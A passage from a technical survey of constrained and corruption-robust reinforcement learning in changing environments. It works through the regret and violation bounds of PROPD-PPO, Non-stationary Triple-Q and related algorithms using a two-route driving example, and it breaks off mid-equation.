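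*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that regret also no longer grows exponentially with H if the agent sees the full transition function after each episode, even if it observes rewards only along its own path. However, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard even when the agent sees all transitions and rewards after each episode.

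Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, avoid the impossibility by letting the bound grow with the amount of corruption in the transitions,

C_P = min_P Σ_{k=1}^{K} Σ_{h=1}^{H} max_{s,a} ‖P_{k,h}(· | s, a) − P_h(· | s, a)‖₁.

The minimum runs over all fixed transition probabilities P. C_P is zero if the transitions never change and at most 2HK. Regret against the best fixed policy is of order √K + C_P, even if the rewards change arbitrarily. Earlier bounds also grew with reward corruption, so they were useless when rewards changed a lot but transitions did not.

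The algorithm keeps all its data and widens its confidence intervals to allow for corruption. After n visits to a state and action, corruption can have shifted the observed frequencies by at most C_P/n, so the algorithm widens the interval by an amount of that order. Wider intervals do not fully correct the loss estimates. The algorithm estimates the loss in a state by dividing the observed loss by an upper bound on the probability of reaching that state. On a corrupted day, the true probability may be much higher than that bound, which makes the estimate too high.

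Jin and colleagues correct for this with a bonus that makes rarely visited states more attractive. Ideally the bonus would apply only in corrupted episodes, but the agent can't tell which those are. So for each state and each level of rarity, the algorithm adds the bonus in the first C_P/(2H) episodes, which is enough to cover the total error by the end of the run. A further step removes the need to know C_P in advance.

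Suppose the chance of a traffic jam rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If this happens on 100 separate days, C_P is 20, far less than √K, which is about 316 when K = 100,000. If the chance rises at the midpoint and stays at 0.2, C_P is 10,000. The bound also applies only to MDPs without constraints, and Stradi and colleagues' bounds for CMDPs don't cover changing transitions.

C_P also grows in proportion to K if a single step changes arbitrarily in every episode, as when one junction out of 17 has unreliable signs. Schlisselberg and colleagues study the case where Λ consecutive steps change arbitrarily and the others are fixed. Their algorithm has regret of order H√(K S³A^{Λ+1}) against the best policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. With two consecutive unreliable junctions and two turns at each, A^{Λ+1} is 8, compared with the 131,072 possible sequences of 17 turns that a driver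 might otherwise have to try. The regret bound requires the agent to know which steps are unreliable. If it doesn't, the regret has an additional term of order K^{2/3}.

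## A primal-dual algorithm with restarts, and its bounds

Restarts discard old data, but an agent with a cost budget must also keep its Lagrange multiplier μ up to date, because the right weight on cost changes with the environment. Ding and Lavaei combine restarts with multiplier updates in Periodically Restarted Optimistic Primal-Dual Proximal Policy Optimization, or PROPD-PPO. Proximal policy optimisation methods improve a policy step by step, keeping each new policy close to the last. "Primal-dual" means the agent updates the policy and the multiplier together.

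### One episode, line by line

The agent begins with μ = 0 and the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. It keeps estimates Q_r(s, a) and Q_g(s, a) of the reward and cost from the current step to the end of the episode, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In episode k it does the following:

1. If k is the first episode of a block of L episodes, it resets the policy to uniform and sets Q_r and Q_g to zero.
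2. At every step and state, it sets π_k(a | s) in proportion to π_{k−1}(a | s) · exp(α[Q_r(s, a) − μ_{k−1}Q_g(s, a)]).
3. It runs this policy and observes the rewards and costs of the states and actions it visits.
4. It moves the multiplier to μ_{k−1} + η(V̂_g − b − ξμ_{k−1}), where V̂_g is its latest estimate of the policy's expected cost, and then clips the result to the range from 0 to χ.
5. It computes new estimates Q_r, Q_g and V̂_g from the data collected since the last evaluation restart. These restarts come every W episodes.

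The exponential rule in line 2 gives the policy that maximises the penalised value Q_r − μQ_g, averaged over the policy's actions, minus 1/α times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a small step size α keeps the new policy close to the old one.

With two routes, each update multiplies the odds of going fast by exp(α(0.8 − cμ)), where c is the fast route's cost. In the example with a lasting switch, c rises from 0.2 to 0.9 halfway through 10,000 episodes. If the driver knows γ = 0.3, the theorem's formulas give α = 0.0176, η = 0.01, L = 289, W = 742 and χ = 6.67. While c is 0.2 and μ is zero, the odds of going fast grow by 1.4% per episode, so a driver who starts a block at even odds goes fast 98% of the time by its end.

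The reset in line 1 is necessary because these small changes accumulate. Without resets, 5,000 episodes at the low cost would leave the driver with almost no chance of choosing the slow route. Even if μ were 2 after the roadworks began, the driver would need another 4,000 episodes to return to even odds. A method for fixed environments by Ding and colleagues also mixes a little of the uniform policy into every update. Ding and Lavaei avoid this mixing with a sharper analysis of a single update.

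Each reset reduces reward because the driver must learn again to prefer the fast route. Even with exact estimates, the driver loses about 38 in reward in each block while the cost is low, or about 650 over the 17 complete blocks before the switch. The proof bounds this loss by log|A|/α per reset at each step of the episode, which is 39 here, so this part of the analysis is tight.

The resets keep the current multiplier, whereas full restarts return every quantity to its starting value. An agent that already penalizes cost heavily therefore doesn't have to relearn that penalty after every reset.

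The evaluation in line 5 works backwards from the last step of the episode. In a finite environment, the agent averages the data it has seen since the last evaluation restart, then optimistically raises the reward estimates and lowers the cost estimates. In a linear environment, it fits parameters by least squares and makes the same kind of adjustment. In both cases, it estimates the value of its current policy rather than solving for an optimal one. The choice of W trades off having too little data against using stale data.

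### Two ways to keep the multiplier from spoiling the bound

The multiplier appears in the regret bound. Ding and Lavaei first prove an inequality that, in cost form, reads

regret ≤ δ₁ + ηH²(K + 1) + (αH² + ηξ² − ξ) Σ_k μ_k² + Σ_k μ_k e_k.

Here δ₁ collects the terms without a multiplier, such as the effect of the resets and the drift of the best policy within a block. The term e_k is how much the estimates overstate costs in total along the path of the best policy in episode k. A large multiplier makes the policy updates less accurate, which produces the term αH²μ_k², and also magnifies errors in the cost estimates. The bound is useful only if both effects stay small, and the paper gives two alternative assumptions for this.

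Under the first assumption, the agent knows each block's local variation budgets, B_g and B_P, in advance, and every episode has some feasible policy. The paper defines these budgets for the blocks between policy resets, but the proof applies them to the evaluation blocks. No policy has to satisfy the constraint strictly, so the optimal multiplier has no known upper bound. For example, if the slow route cost 0.299 and the fast one 0.301, μ* would be 400.

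The algorithm therefore sets χ to infinity and uses the regularisation term ξ, which pulls μ towards zero by a fraction ηξ of its value in every episode. The theorems use ξ = 2αH², so αH² is half of ξ, and ηξ² is at most the other half when ηξ ≤ 1/2. The coefficient of Σμ_k² is then at most zero, and the term drops out of the bound.

The errors e_k still matter because an unbounded multiplier could magnify even a small one without limit. To prevent this, the agent lowers its cost estimate at each step by an extra allowance. In finite environments, the allowance is B_g + H · B_P for the current block, which also bounds how much the cost of a fixed policy can change. Estimates with this allowance never overstate the cost, so Σμ_k e_k is at most zero. In linear environments, the allowance also includes factors for the number of features and grows with √W.

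This optimism can keep the agent from responding to the change it is meant to cover. In the block that contains the switch, the local budget is 0.7, so the driver subtracts 0.7 from the estimated cost of the fast route. Even a perfect estimate of 0.9 then becomes 0.2, which is within the budget, so μ stays at zero until the block ends. If the switch came at the start of a block of 742 episodes and the driver always went fast, the excess would reach about 445 before μ increased.

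The second assumption is that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin γ in every episode, and that the agent knows γ. Every optimal multiplier is then at most H/γ. The algorithm caps μ at χ = 2H/γ, sets ξ to zero and drops the extra allowance. The sum of μ_k² is at most Kχ², and a smaller step size α limits its effect on regret. Since μ_k never exceeds χ, stale cost data add at most about χW(B_g + H · B_P) to the bound.

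Ding and Lavaei recommend the local-budget assumption where forecasts exist, as for demand in supply chains and energy systems. It also suits problems in which only the rewards change, such as avoiding collisions in a maze while chasing a moving target, since the constraint's local budgets are then zero. The margin assumption suits problems in which γ is fairly large.

### The four theorems

The bounds below hold with high probability and omit constant and logarithmic factors. B and B_* are the variation budgets for the environment and the best policy, and d is the number of features in a linear environment. Violation is cumulative.

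| Environment | What the agent knows about the constraint | Dynamic regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Local variation budgets | S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/3}(B + B_*)^{1/3} K^{(1+ρ)/2} | S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/3}(B + B_*)^{1/3} K^{(2−ρ)/2} |
| Finite | Margin γ | S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/2}(B + B_*)^{1/3} K^{2/3}/γ | Same as regret |
| Linear | Local variation budgets | d^{9/8}H^{5/2}(√d·B + B_*)^{1/3} K^{3/4} | Same as regret |
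| Linear | Margin γ | d^{9/8}H^{5/2}(√d·B + B_*)^{1/3} K^{3/4}/γ | Same as regret |

The parameter ρ in the first row lies between 1/3 and 1/2 and sets the policy's step size, which is proportional to K^{−ρ}. At ρ = 1/3, regret is of order K^{2/3} and violation of order K^{5/6}. At ρ = 1/2, both are of order K^{3/4}. Linear environments have no trade-off between regret and violation, because the error in evaluating the policy is of order K^{3/4} and outweighs the rest.

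Finite environments are a special case of linear ones, with d = S²A, but they need their own theorems because the linear bounds are much looser for them. With 20 states and 5 actions, d is 2,000 and the factor d^{9/8} in the linear bounds is about 5,200, whereas the factor S^{2/3}A^{1/3} in the finite bounds is about 13. The linear regret bounds match those of earlier restart methods in their dependence on K. Ding and Lavaei call this dependence optimal, but Wei and Luo had already reached K^{2/3} in a closely related linear setting by testing for changes.

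Which assumption gives the smaller bound depends on γ and the length of the run. For the lasting switch over 10,000 episodes, the margin bound is about 2,470 for both regret and violation. With local budgets and ρ = 1/2, both bounds are about 1,600. With ρ = 1/3, the regret bound falls to about 740 but the violation bound rises to about 3,440. The margin bound grows more slowly with K, but at γ = 0.3 it becomes smaller than the ρ = 1/2 bound only after about 1.9 million episodes, when K^{1/12} exceeds 1/γ. These bounds omit constants. For comparison, a driver who ignored the roadworks and went fast throughout would exceed the budget by 3,000 in the second half.

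### Getting a violation bound out of a regret bound

The analysis naturally controls a mixture of regret and violation. Write x_k for the expected cost minus the budget in episode k, and X for the sum of all x_k. With the margin, the multiplier update guarantees that for every fixed price μ between 0 and χ,

Σ_k (μ − μ_k) x̂_k ≤ μ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2,

where x̂_k uses the estimated cost. In other words, the agent's changing prices do almost as well as any fixed price would have done. Adding this to the bound on the Lagrangian and choosing μ = χ gives

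regret + χX ≤ δ₃,

where δ₃ is of order K^{2/3} in finite environments, apart from its other factors. This alone doesn't bound X, because regret can be very negative when the agent overspends.

Strong duality limits how negative regret can get. In a fixed environment, an agent that violates the constraint by X in total gains at most μ*X in reward, so regret is at least −μ*X. Then (χ − μ*)X ≤ δ₃, and since χ is at least 2μ*, the violation is at most 2δ₃/χ. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same step, with a multiplier at least twice the optimal one, for environments whose transition probabilities depend on a small number of features that the agent must learn.

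Ding and Lavaei extend the step to changing environments, requiring only that χ be at least twice the largest optimal multiplier of any episode. The extension fails as their proof sketch states it, and the two routes provide a counterexample. Suppose the fast route costs 0.6 in the first 5,000 episodes and 0.06 in the rest, and the driver always takes it. The driver earns 0.4 more per episode than the best feasible policy in the first half and the same as that policy in the second, so total regret is −2,000. The total excess X is 1,500 − 1,200 = 300. With χ = 6.67, regret + χX is zero, so the step would imply that there is no violation, even though X is 300.

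The step fails because μ*_k falls from 1.33 in the first half to zero in the second. The driver can therefore overspend in the first half to gain reward, then save the same amount in the second half without losing any. PROPD-PPO would behave differently from this driver because its multiplier would rise in the first half, but the separation step doesn't use that fact.

The gap looks repairable if the proof compares μ_k with the moving target μ*_k + H/γ, which always lies within the cap 2H/γ, instead of with the fixed value χ. Duality then removes the μ*_k part and leaves (H/γ)X, but the violation bound gains a term of up to 2P/η, where P is the total distance the optimal multiplier moves over the run. For the lasting switch, P is 0.889 and the extra term is about 178. The theorems contain no such term, and a small variation budget doesn't guarantee that P is small. For example, if the fast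 route's cost rises from 0.299 to 0.301, μ* jumps from 0 to 2.66.

*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) describes a related difficulty with duality-based proofs. When rewards change, the mixture of regret and violation compares the agent with a different best policy in each episode. That comparison is hard to bound unless the agent knows the episode's rewards before the episode begins. In Ding and Lavaei's analysis, comparing against a changing best policy produces the term B_*.

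With local budgets, no bound on μ* is available, so the proof takes a different route. It uses only the fact that regret is at least −HK, because no episode can earn more than H above the best feasible policy. For every price μ ≥ 0, this leads to

μX − (ξK/2 + 1/(2η)) μ² ≤ δ₂,

where δ₂ is of order HK. The left side is largest at μ = X/(ξK + 1/η), and putting in this value gives X ≤ √(2(ξK + 1/η)δ₂). Since ξ is of order K^{−ρ}, the expression under the root is of order K^{2−ρ}, and the violation is of order K^{(2−ρ)/2}. The crude bound on regret is what makes the violation rate worse than with a margin, but the argument never refers to μ*_k, so the counterexample doesn't affect it.

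### How long the multiplier lags behind a change

After a change, the driver also accumulates violation while the multiplier catches up. Suppose, as a simplification, that the driver knows the new cost immediately and goes fast whenever μ is below the optimal multiplier. When the roadworks begin, the optimal multiplier becomes 0.889, but μ is still zero. With η = 0.01, each fast trip raises μ by 0.006, so μ takes about 148 episodes to catch up. The driver accumulates about 89 units of violation in that time, as did the driver who used Qiu and colleagues' tally.

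This total doesn't depend directly on how far each trip exceeds the budget. Every unit of excess raises μ by η, so the climb always takes μ*/η units, or μ*√K when η = 1/√K. A milder change can cause more total violation. If the fast route's cost rose only to 0.5, the optimal multiplier would be 1.6 and each trip would exceed the budget by 0.2, so the climb would take 800 episodes and 160 units of violation. With a million episodes and a cost of 0.9, the total violation would be 889 units, spread over 0.15% of the run instead of 1.5%.

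The real algorithm differs from this simplified driver in several ways:

- Its policy doesn't switch at μ = 0.889. That is only the point at which the odds of going fast stop growing, and they fall once μ goes higher. With the parameters above, the next reset to the uniform policy comes before the odds have fallen back to even.
- Its cost estimate also lags. The midpoint of the run falls 548 episodes into an evaluation block. If all of those trips were fast, the average would need 91 new trips to pass 0.3, even without any optimism.
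- Just after a policy reset, the driver goes fast only half the time and exceeds the budget by 0.15 per episode instead of 0.6.

The actual excess therefore depends on where the change falls within the two kinds of block.

Keeping the multiplier through resets matters here because returning μ to zero at every policy reset would make the simplified driver repeat the climb after each of the 17 resets in the second half, adding about 1,500 units of violation. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies problems without states in which the constraint changes only a few times, and it resets the multiplier to zero only at those changes. In its analysis, the multiplier reaches the correct level within a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the length of the stretch between changes. With PROPD-PPO's step size, the climb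 takes on the order of √K episodes, so recovering that quickly would require much larger steps. The online convex optimization paper's violation bound, of order √L_j for a stretch of L_j rounds, would still allow the slower climb.

Under the local-budget assumption, the regularisation also causes a lasting excess over the budget. The term ξμ pulls the multiplier down in every episode, so the multiplier stays at 0.889 only with a steady excess of 0.889ξ per episode. For the lasting switch at ρ = 1/2, ξ is 0.025, and the simplified driver would exceed the budget by about 0.023 per episode, or 113 over the second half. At ρ = 1/3, ξ is 0.118 and the excess over the second half is about 520.

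### What the agent must know, and what the violation count leaves out

In addition to both assumptions, the agent must know B and B_*, or upper bounds on them, because the formulas for α, L and W contain them. Ding and Lavaei assume that an oracle provides these numbers, and justify this by noting that theirs is among the first work on changing CMDPs. B_* is harder to obtain, because computing it requires the best policy of every episode, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

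Overestimating the budgets weakens the guarantee, and underestimating them means the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the agent tunes L for one switch, but the fast route's cost switches ten times. The part of the bound that comes from drift within blocks then grows tenfold, whereas with the right L it would grow only by a factor of 10^{1/3}, or about 2.15. *Bandits in Flux* presents a primal-dual method for one-step problems that doesn't require this tuning in advance, and other work does the same for problems with states.

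Another objection is that the theorems bound cumulative violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. In the lasting-switch example, this hides the multiplier's lag completely. Before the switch, always going fast is 0.1 under the budget per episode, which adds up to 500 over 5,000 episodes, so the 89 units of violation that follow leave the cumulative violation at zero. The driver could have gone fast for 833 episodes after the roadworks began without any cumulative violation.

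Ding and Lavaei's defence of counting violation over the long run only partly answers this. In supply chains and energy systems, earlier savings can indeed cover a later shortfall. But although some violation is unavoidable when the agent doesn't know a changing constraint, that doesn't justify letting earlier safe episodes cancel it. A bound on positive violation also allows for mistakes while the agent learns, as Zuo and colleagues' bound does for fixed environments.

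## Zero cumulative violation through a tightened constraint

Ding and Lavaei's bounds allow the total excess over the budget to grow with K. An agent can remove this growth by aiming below the budget, so that the planned margin offsets its mistakes. Wei and colleagues use this idea in Non-stationary Triple-Q, their algorithm for changing environments, and prove that its cumulative violation is zero if the run is long enough. The algorithm extends one for fixed environments from *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021).

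### Two tables and a queue

Triple-Q is model-free, so the agent never estimates transition probabilities. For each step of the episode, it keeps a table Q_r(s, a) of estimated future reward and a table Q_g(s, a) of estimated future cost. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the reward tables have 200 entries in total, as do the cost tables, while a method that counts transitions needs 2,000. The third "Q" is a queue Z, a single number that tracks past constraint violation.

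In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q_r(s, a) − (Z/η) Q_g(s, a),

so Z/η plays the role of the Lagrange multiplier μ. After each step the agent moves both table entries towards what it has just observed. The new reward estimate, for example, is a weighted average of the old one and the sum of three things: the reward received, the estimated reward from the next state, and a bonus for uncertainty. The cost table works in the same way, except that the agent subtracts the bonus.

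For the next state, the agent takes both the reward and cost estimates from the action with the best combined value. If it took the best entry from each table separately, it could pair the fast route's reward with the slow route's cost, a combination that no policy achieves.

The agent updates the queue only once per frame, a block of N episodes:

Z ← max{Z + (average estimated cost per episode in the frame) − (b − ε), 0}.

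The name comes from the theory of networks, where a queue grows when work arrives faster than a server can clear it. Here estimated cost adds to the queue and the budget reduces it. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a similar tally, but updates it after every episode and compares costs with the true budget b, whereas Triple-Q compares them with b − ε.

Updating the queue so rarely gives the agent time to learn good tables for one penalty on cost before the penalty changes. Estimates made under the old penalty are then partly out of date, so Wei, Liu and Ying restart the visit counts in every frame and use a learning rate that gives recent observations more weight than a plain average would. With K = 10^6, the 100th visit to a state and action gets a weight of 0.145 instead of 0.01.

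### Frames and a bonus for drift

Non-stationary Triple-Q needs few changes, because the original algorithm already restarts in frames. At the end of each frame, the agent now resets both tables to their most optimistic values, but it keeps the queue. The frame length also depends on the variation budget B:

N = K^{3/5}/B^{2/3}.

For K = 10^6 and B = 8, K^{3/5} is 3,981 and B^{2/3} is 4, so a frame has about 995 episodes and the run has about 1,005 frames. The scale factor η is K^{1/5}B^{1/3}, or about 31.7.

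The agent also adds 2Hb̃ to every bonus, where b̃ is an upper bound on how much the environment changes within any frame. This keeps the combined value estimates optimistic even when they use data from earlier in the frame.

Wei and colleagues assume that b̃ times the number of frames is at most B, a condition they describe as common in this literature. In effect, it requires the change to be spread evenly over the run, so in the example no frame may contain a change of more than 0.008. The roadworks raise the fast route's cost by 0.7 in a single frame, so the theorem does not cover them.

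Choosing larger parameters doesn't solve this. If the driver sets b̃ to 0.7, the algorithm subtracts a drift bonus of 1.4 from every observed cost in every frame, so the fast route always appears to have no cost. If the driver instead overstates B until the condition holds, B must be at least 0.34K^{6/5}, or 5.4 million for K = 10^6, and a frame would then be shorter than one episode.

### How a tighter budget cancels the excess

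The queue gives a direct bound on violation. In each frame Z rises by at least the average estimated cost minus b plus ε, because taking the maximum with zero can only increase it. Multiplying by N and adding up the frames gives

total excess ≤ N · Z_end − Kε + (total underestimate of cost),

where Z_end is the queue at the end of the run. The last term is there because the queue uses optimistic cost estimates. Without ε, the right-hand side would be positive and would grow with K. With it, the agent saves ε per episode, and if Kε is larger than the other two terms together, the total excess is at most zero.

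This works only if the queue stays short. Wei and colleagues show that it does, using the fact that some policy stays under the budget by the margin γ. When Z is large, the agent gives most of its weight to cost and does nearly as well on cost as that policy. If ε is at most γ/2, that policy is still at least γ/2 below the tightened budget, so a large queue shrinks on average. The expected queue is then at most of order η/γ, up to logarithms and factors of H. The agent doesn't need to know γ for this, whereas Ding and Lavaei's margin version needs γ to cap the multiplier.

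The two routes show the sizes involved. Suppose the driver uses the settings for K = 10^6 and B = 8, but the fast route happens to cost 0.9 throughout, and all estimates are exact. The optimal multiplier of 0.889 corresponds to a queue of 28.2, so N · Z_end is about 28,000. Four choices of ε give the following results:

| ε | Total excess over the budget | Fast trips once the queue has settled |
|---|---|---|
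| 0 | 28,000 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 31% |
| 0.05 | −22,000 | 28% |
| 0.35 | −273,000 | 0% |

At ε = 0.05 the planned savings of 50,000 exceed the 28,000, and the cumulative violation is zero. This lowers the driver's reward by 0.044 per episode.

The driver is unsafe before the cumulative violation reaches zero. The queue starts empty, so the driver goes fast for the first 44 frames, or about 43,800 episodes, and exceeds the budget by 0.6 in each episode. Later episodes below the budget do not offset this excess until around episode 560,000.

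The driver also does not settle on the best policy, which mixes the routes in every episode. Triple-Q always takes the action with the highest combined value, and the queue is constant within a frame, so this driver takes one route for a whole frame. Each fast frame exceeds the budget by about 600 in total, and two or three slow frames then drain the queue. The positive violation over the run is about 186,000.

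The theorem bounds the expected total violation over all episodes, so a single run may end over budget if others end below it. For fixed environments, Wei, Liu and Ying also prove that the total is within budget with high probability. The theorem for changing environments bounds only the expected total.

### When the tightening uses up the margin

In the last row of the table, ε exceeds γ = 0.3. The tightened budget is then −0.05, which no policy can meet because cost is never negative. Even if the driver always goes slow, the queue grows by 0.05 in every frame. The weight on cost therefore rises without limit, the driver never goes fast again, and it loses 0.267 of reward in every episode.

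For smaller ε, Wei and colleagues bound the loss by mixing two policies. Take the best feasible policy with probability 1 − ε/γ and the strictly safe one with probability ε/γ. The expected cost is at most

(1 − ε/γ) b + (ε/γ)(b − γ) = b − ε,

so the mixture meets the tightened budget. It gives up at most a fraction ε/γ of the best policy's reward, which is at most H, so the loss is no more than Hε/γ per episode. At c = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the driver replaces a third of the best policy with "always slow". The share of fast trips falls from 33% to 22%, and the loss is 0.089. The bound gives 0.333, because it ignores what the slow route earns and assumes that the best policy earns the maximum.

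The algorithm sets

ε = 8√(SAH⁶ι³) · B^{1/3}/K^{1/5}, with ι = 128 ln(√(2SAH) · K).

More change therefore uses up more of the margin. If B grows eightfold, ε doubles, and returning ε to its original value takes about 32 times as many episodes.

If the environment drifts at a steady speed, B is proportional to K and the tightening ε grows as K^{2/15}. A run ten times as long then needs a tightening at least 36% larger, and ε eventually exceeds any fixed γ. The tightening shrinks with longer runs only if B grows more slowly than K^{3/5}.

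### The theorem and its threshold

For sufficiently large K, the theorem of Wei and colleagues gives

- dynamic regret of order H⁴√(SA) · B^{1/3}K^{4/5}, up to logarithms;
- zero cumulative violation.

The regret bound in the proof contains a factor of 1/γ from the tightening that the theorem statement omits. The proof also has a term of order K^{4/5}/B^{1/3}, so the stated bound is meant for B of about 1 or more.

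The power of K is the same as for the original Triple-Q in a fixed environment. Restarts usually make the rate worse, but Triple-Q's rate was already slower because it updates its queue in frames. The error from stale data adds only a term of order B^{1/3}K^{3/5}.

The margin version of Ding and Lavaei's algorithm has a regret bound that grows as K^{2/3}, more slowly than Non-stationary Triple-Q's, but its violation bound also grows as K^{2/3}. If we keep only the factors of K and B, the regret bounds at K = 10^6 and B = 8 are about 126,000 for Non-stationary Triple-Q and 20,000 for Ding and Lavaei's algorithm.

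How large must K be? The statement requires

K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/γ)⁵ and K ≥ e^{1/γ}.

The first condition makes ε at most γ/2, though strictly the expression in brackets needs another factor of B^{1/3}, which appears in the proof but not in the statement. The second condition makes the logarithms in ε large enough to cover the 1/γ in the queue bound.

Take 10 states, 4 actions, H = 5 and γ = 1. Then √(SAH⁶) is 790.6, √(2SAH) is 20, and the first condition becomes

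K^{1/5} ≥ 12,649 · (128 ln(20K))^{3/2}.

K appears on both sides, so the threshold has to be found by trial. At K = 10^52, ln(20K) is 122.7 and ι is about 15,700. The right-hand side is then 2.5 · 10^10, and its fifth power is about 10^52. With the missing factor and B = 8, the threshold rises to about 4 · 10^53.

No agent will ever run that many episodes. The threshold is this large because the proof needs every estimate to hold at once with high probability and uses loose constants throughout. The fifth power magnifies these constants, so one that is ten times too large raises the threshold 100,000-fold. The factor with ι accounts for 31 of the 52 powers of ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the simplified driver reaches zero violation in a million episodes.

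However, the algorithm's parameters contain the same constants, so an agent can't simply run it as written. For K = 10^6 and B = 8 in this environment, ε is about 80 million, although an episode's total cost is at most 5. From the second frame on, the multiplier is in the millions and the agent ignores reward. The regret bound is also uninformative here, because it is about 500 million even without logarithms, while the regret can't exceed 5 million.

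The condition K ≥ e^{1/γ} is easy to meet at γ = 1 but very hard to meet for strict budgets. With the earlier budget of one crash in 10,000 episodes, γ is at most 0.0001, so K must be at least e^{10,000}, a number with more than 4,300 digits.

### The simulation

Wei and colleagues also test the algorithm in a grid world, where the agent has to reach a destination quickly while avoiding obstacles. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is 5. Rewards and costs change by 0.1/K per episode, and the chance that a move goes as intended starts at 0.95 and rises at the same rate.

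In results averaged over 10 trials, Non-stationary Triple-Q soon found a good policy and kept its cost below the budget. The original Triple-Q exceeded the budget, as did the restarting Q-learning method for problems without constraints.

The second comparison is not very telling, because that method ignores cost. The first is more interesting, since the original Triple-Q has a queue and a tightened budget. But costs move by only about 0.1 over the whole run, so the experiment does not test a sudden change such as the roadworks. The description gives no value for ε. The formula's value would have far exceeded a budget of 5 in any run of practical length, so the simulated agent presumably used a much smaller ε.

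### Environments with linear features

Wei and colleagues give a second algorithm for linear environments with d features, which may have infinitely many states. In each frame the agent fits reward and cost values by least squares, using only that frame's data. Its policy is a soft-max, which gives every action some probability but strongly favours those with the highest combined value. The proof relies on this smoothness, because otherwise a small change in the estimates could change the policy completely. The agent updates the multiplier after every episode and caps it at 2H/γ, so it has to know γ.

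Frames last √(dK/(HB)) episodes. For K = 10^6, B = 8, d = 40 and H = 5, that is 1,000. The dynamic regret is of order

(1 + 1/γ) · d^{5/4}H^{9/4}B^{1/4}K^{3/4},

and the violation has the same order in K and B. Ding and Lavaei's linear bounds have the same power of K, but they also contain B_*, which this algorithm doesn't need to know. If the agent knows how much the environment changes in each frame, both bounds improve to order K^{2/3}.

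Tightening the budget again reduces the violation bound to zero. Here ε is of order (B/K)^{1/4}, so under a steady drift it stays constant instead of growing. The run must still be long enough for ε to be at most γ/2. With d = 40, H = 5, γ = 1 and B = 1, and with hidden constants and logarithms set to 1, the threshold is about 7 · 10^16 episodes. Setting the logarithmic factor ι to 1 in the finite-environment threshold would lower it from 10^52 to about 3 · 10^20.

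The violation proof for linear environments separates violation from regret in the same way as Ding and Lavaei's, so it has the same gap and needs the same repair. The zero-violation result depends on this proof, so it has the gap too. Non-stationary Triple-Q, which is for finite environments, avoids the problem because its violation bound follows directly from the queue.

The frame lengths in both algorithms depend on B, which the agent must know in advance. The same paper also gives versions that try different guesses for B during the run.

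## Bounds on violations that later safe episodes cannot cancel

Ding and Lavaei's algorithm and Non-stationary Triple-Q have bounds only on cumulative violation, so staying below the constraint limit before the environment changes can offset violations afterwards. Some algorithms for changing costs instead bound positive violation, which counts every amount over the limit and ignores amounts under it. These algorithms require fixed transition probabilities and differ mainly in the policy they use as the benchmark for regret.

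### Confidence intervals widened by the corruption

*Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (Stradi et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents NS-SOPS (non-stationary safe optimistic policy search) for corrupted CMDPs. Rewards and costs come from probability distributions that can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The agent observes rewards and costs only for the states and actions it visits, and it knows the corruption C in advance.

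In each episode, the agent solves Efroni and colleagues' optimistic linear program, but with wider confidence intervals. After n visits to a state and action, with m constraints and failure probability δ, the half-width for costs is

√(ln(2mK|S||A|/δ)/(2n)) + C/n + C/K,

or 1 if this sum is larger. The square root covers random noise, as in a fixed environment. The term C/n covers the shift that corruption can cause in an average of n observations, as in Jin and colleagues' method. The term C/K covers the distance between the baseline and the average cost over the whole run.

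With high probability, the optimistic costs are no higher than the run's average costs. The benchmark, which is the best fixed policy that is feasible on average, therefore satisfies the program's constraint in every episode, and the usual argument for optimism bounds the regret. Positive violation depends on how quickly the half-widths shrink. Their noise terms add up to order √K over the run, and the C/n terms add up to about C ln K for each state and action. Up to logarithms in the first term, regret and positive violation are both of order

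H|S|√(|A|K) + |S||A|C ln K.

Stradi and colleagues shorten this to √K + C. Some growth with C is unavoidable against this benchmark, as the two-ending example showed.

The bound is useful in the case of the hundred one-episode spikes, where C is 70 and √K + C is 170. The "Always fast" policy is feasible on average there. A driver who follows it has zero regret and a positive violation of 60, because nobody can foresee the spikes.

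For the lasting switch at the midpoint, C is 3,500 and √K is 100. With the factors for two actions and the logarithm, the corruption term is about 64,500, although positive violation can't exceed 7,000 in 10,000 episodes. The algorithm also fails to respond to the switch. If the driver takes the fast route in the first episode, the average observed cost at the end of the run is 0.55 and the half-width is 0.73, so the optimistic cost is still below zero. The driver goes fast in all 10,000 episodes and exceeds the budget by 3,000, as much as a driver who never noticed the roadworks.

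The driver's regret is about −3,640, so both theorems hold, but they guarantee almost nothing about safety after the change. A longer run doesn't help, because C is 0.35K for any K.

### A penalty that never falls

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that don't contain C. Its algorithm, OMDPD (Optimistic Mirror Descent Primal-Dual), has regret and positive violation of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary picks the costs of every episode. The agent must see the complete cost table after each episode, including entries for actions it didn't take, but it observes rewards only along its own path. The paper's list of contributions includes the same rates for adversarial rewards, but the formal setting and the regret proof assume rewards drawn from a fixed distribution.

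The agent adds up its constraint violations in a running total λ, which never falls because a safe episode adds zero. The penalty weight on violations is βe^{βλ}, with β of order 1/√K, so it grows exponentially as violations accumulate. In each episode, the agent updates its occupancy measure to increase the reward minus this weight times the violation. It then takes a second step that uses the last episode's objective as a prediction of the next one.

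The proof relies on a benchmark that stays within budget in every episode and so never pays the penalty. Leaving out constants and factors for the size of the environment, the analysis of mirror descent gives

e^{βλ} + regret ≤ √K · (1 + βe^{βλ}),

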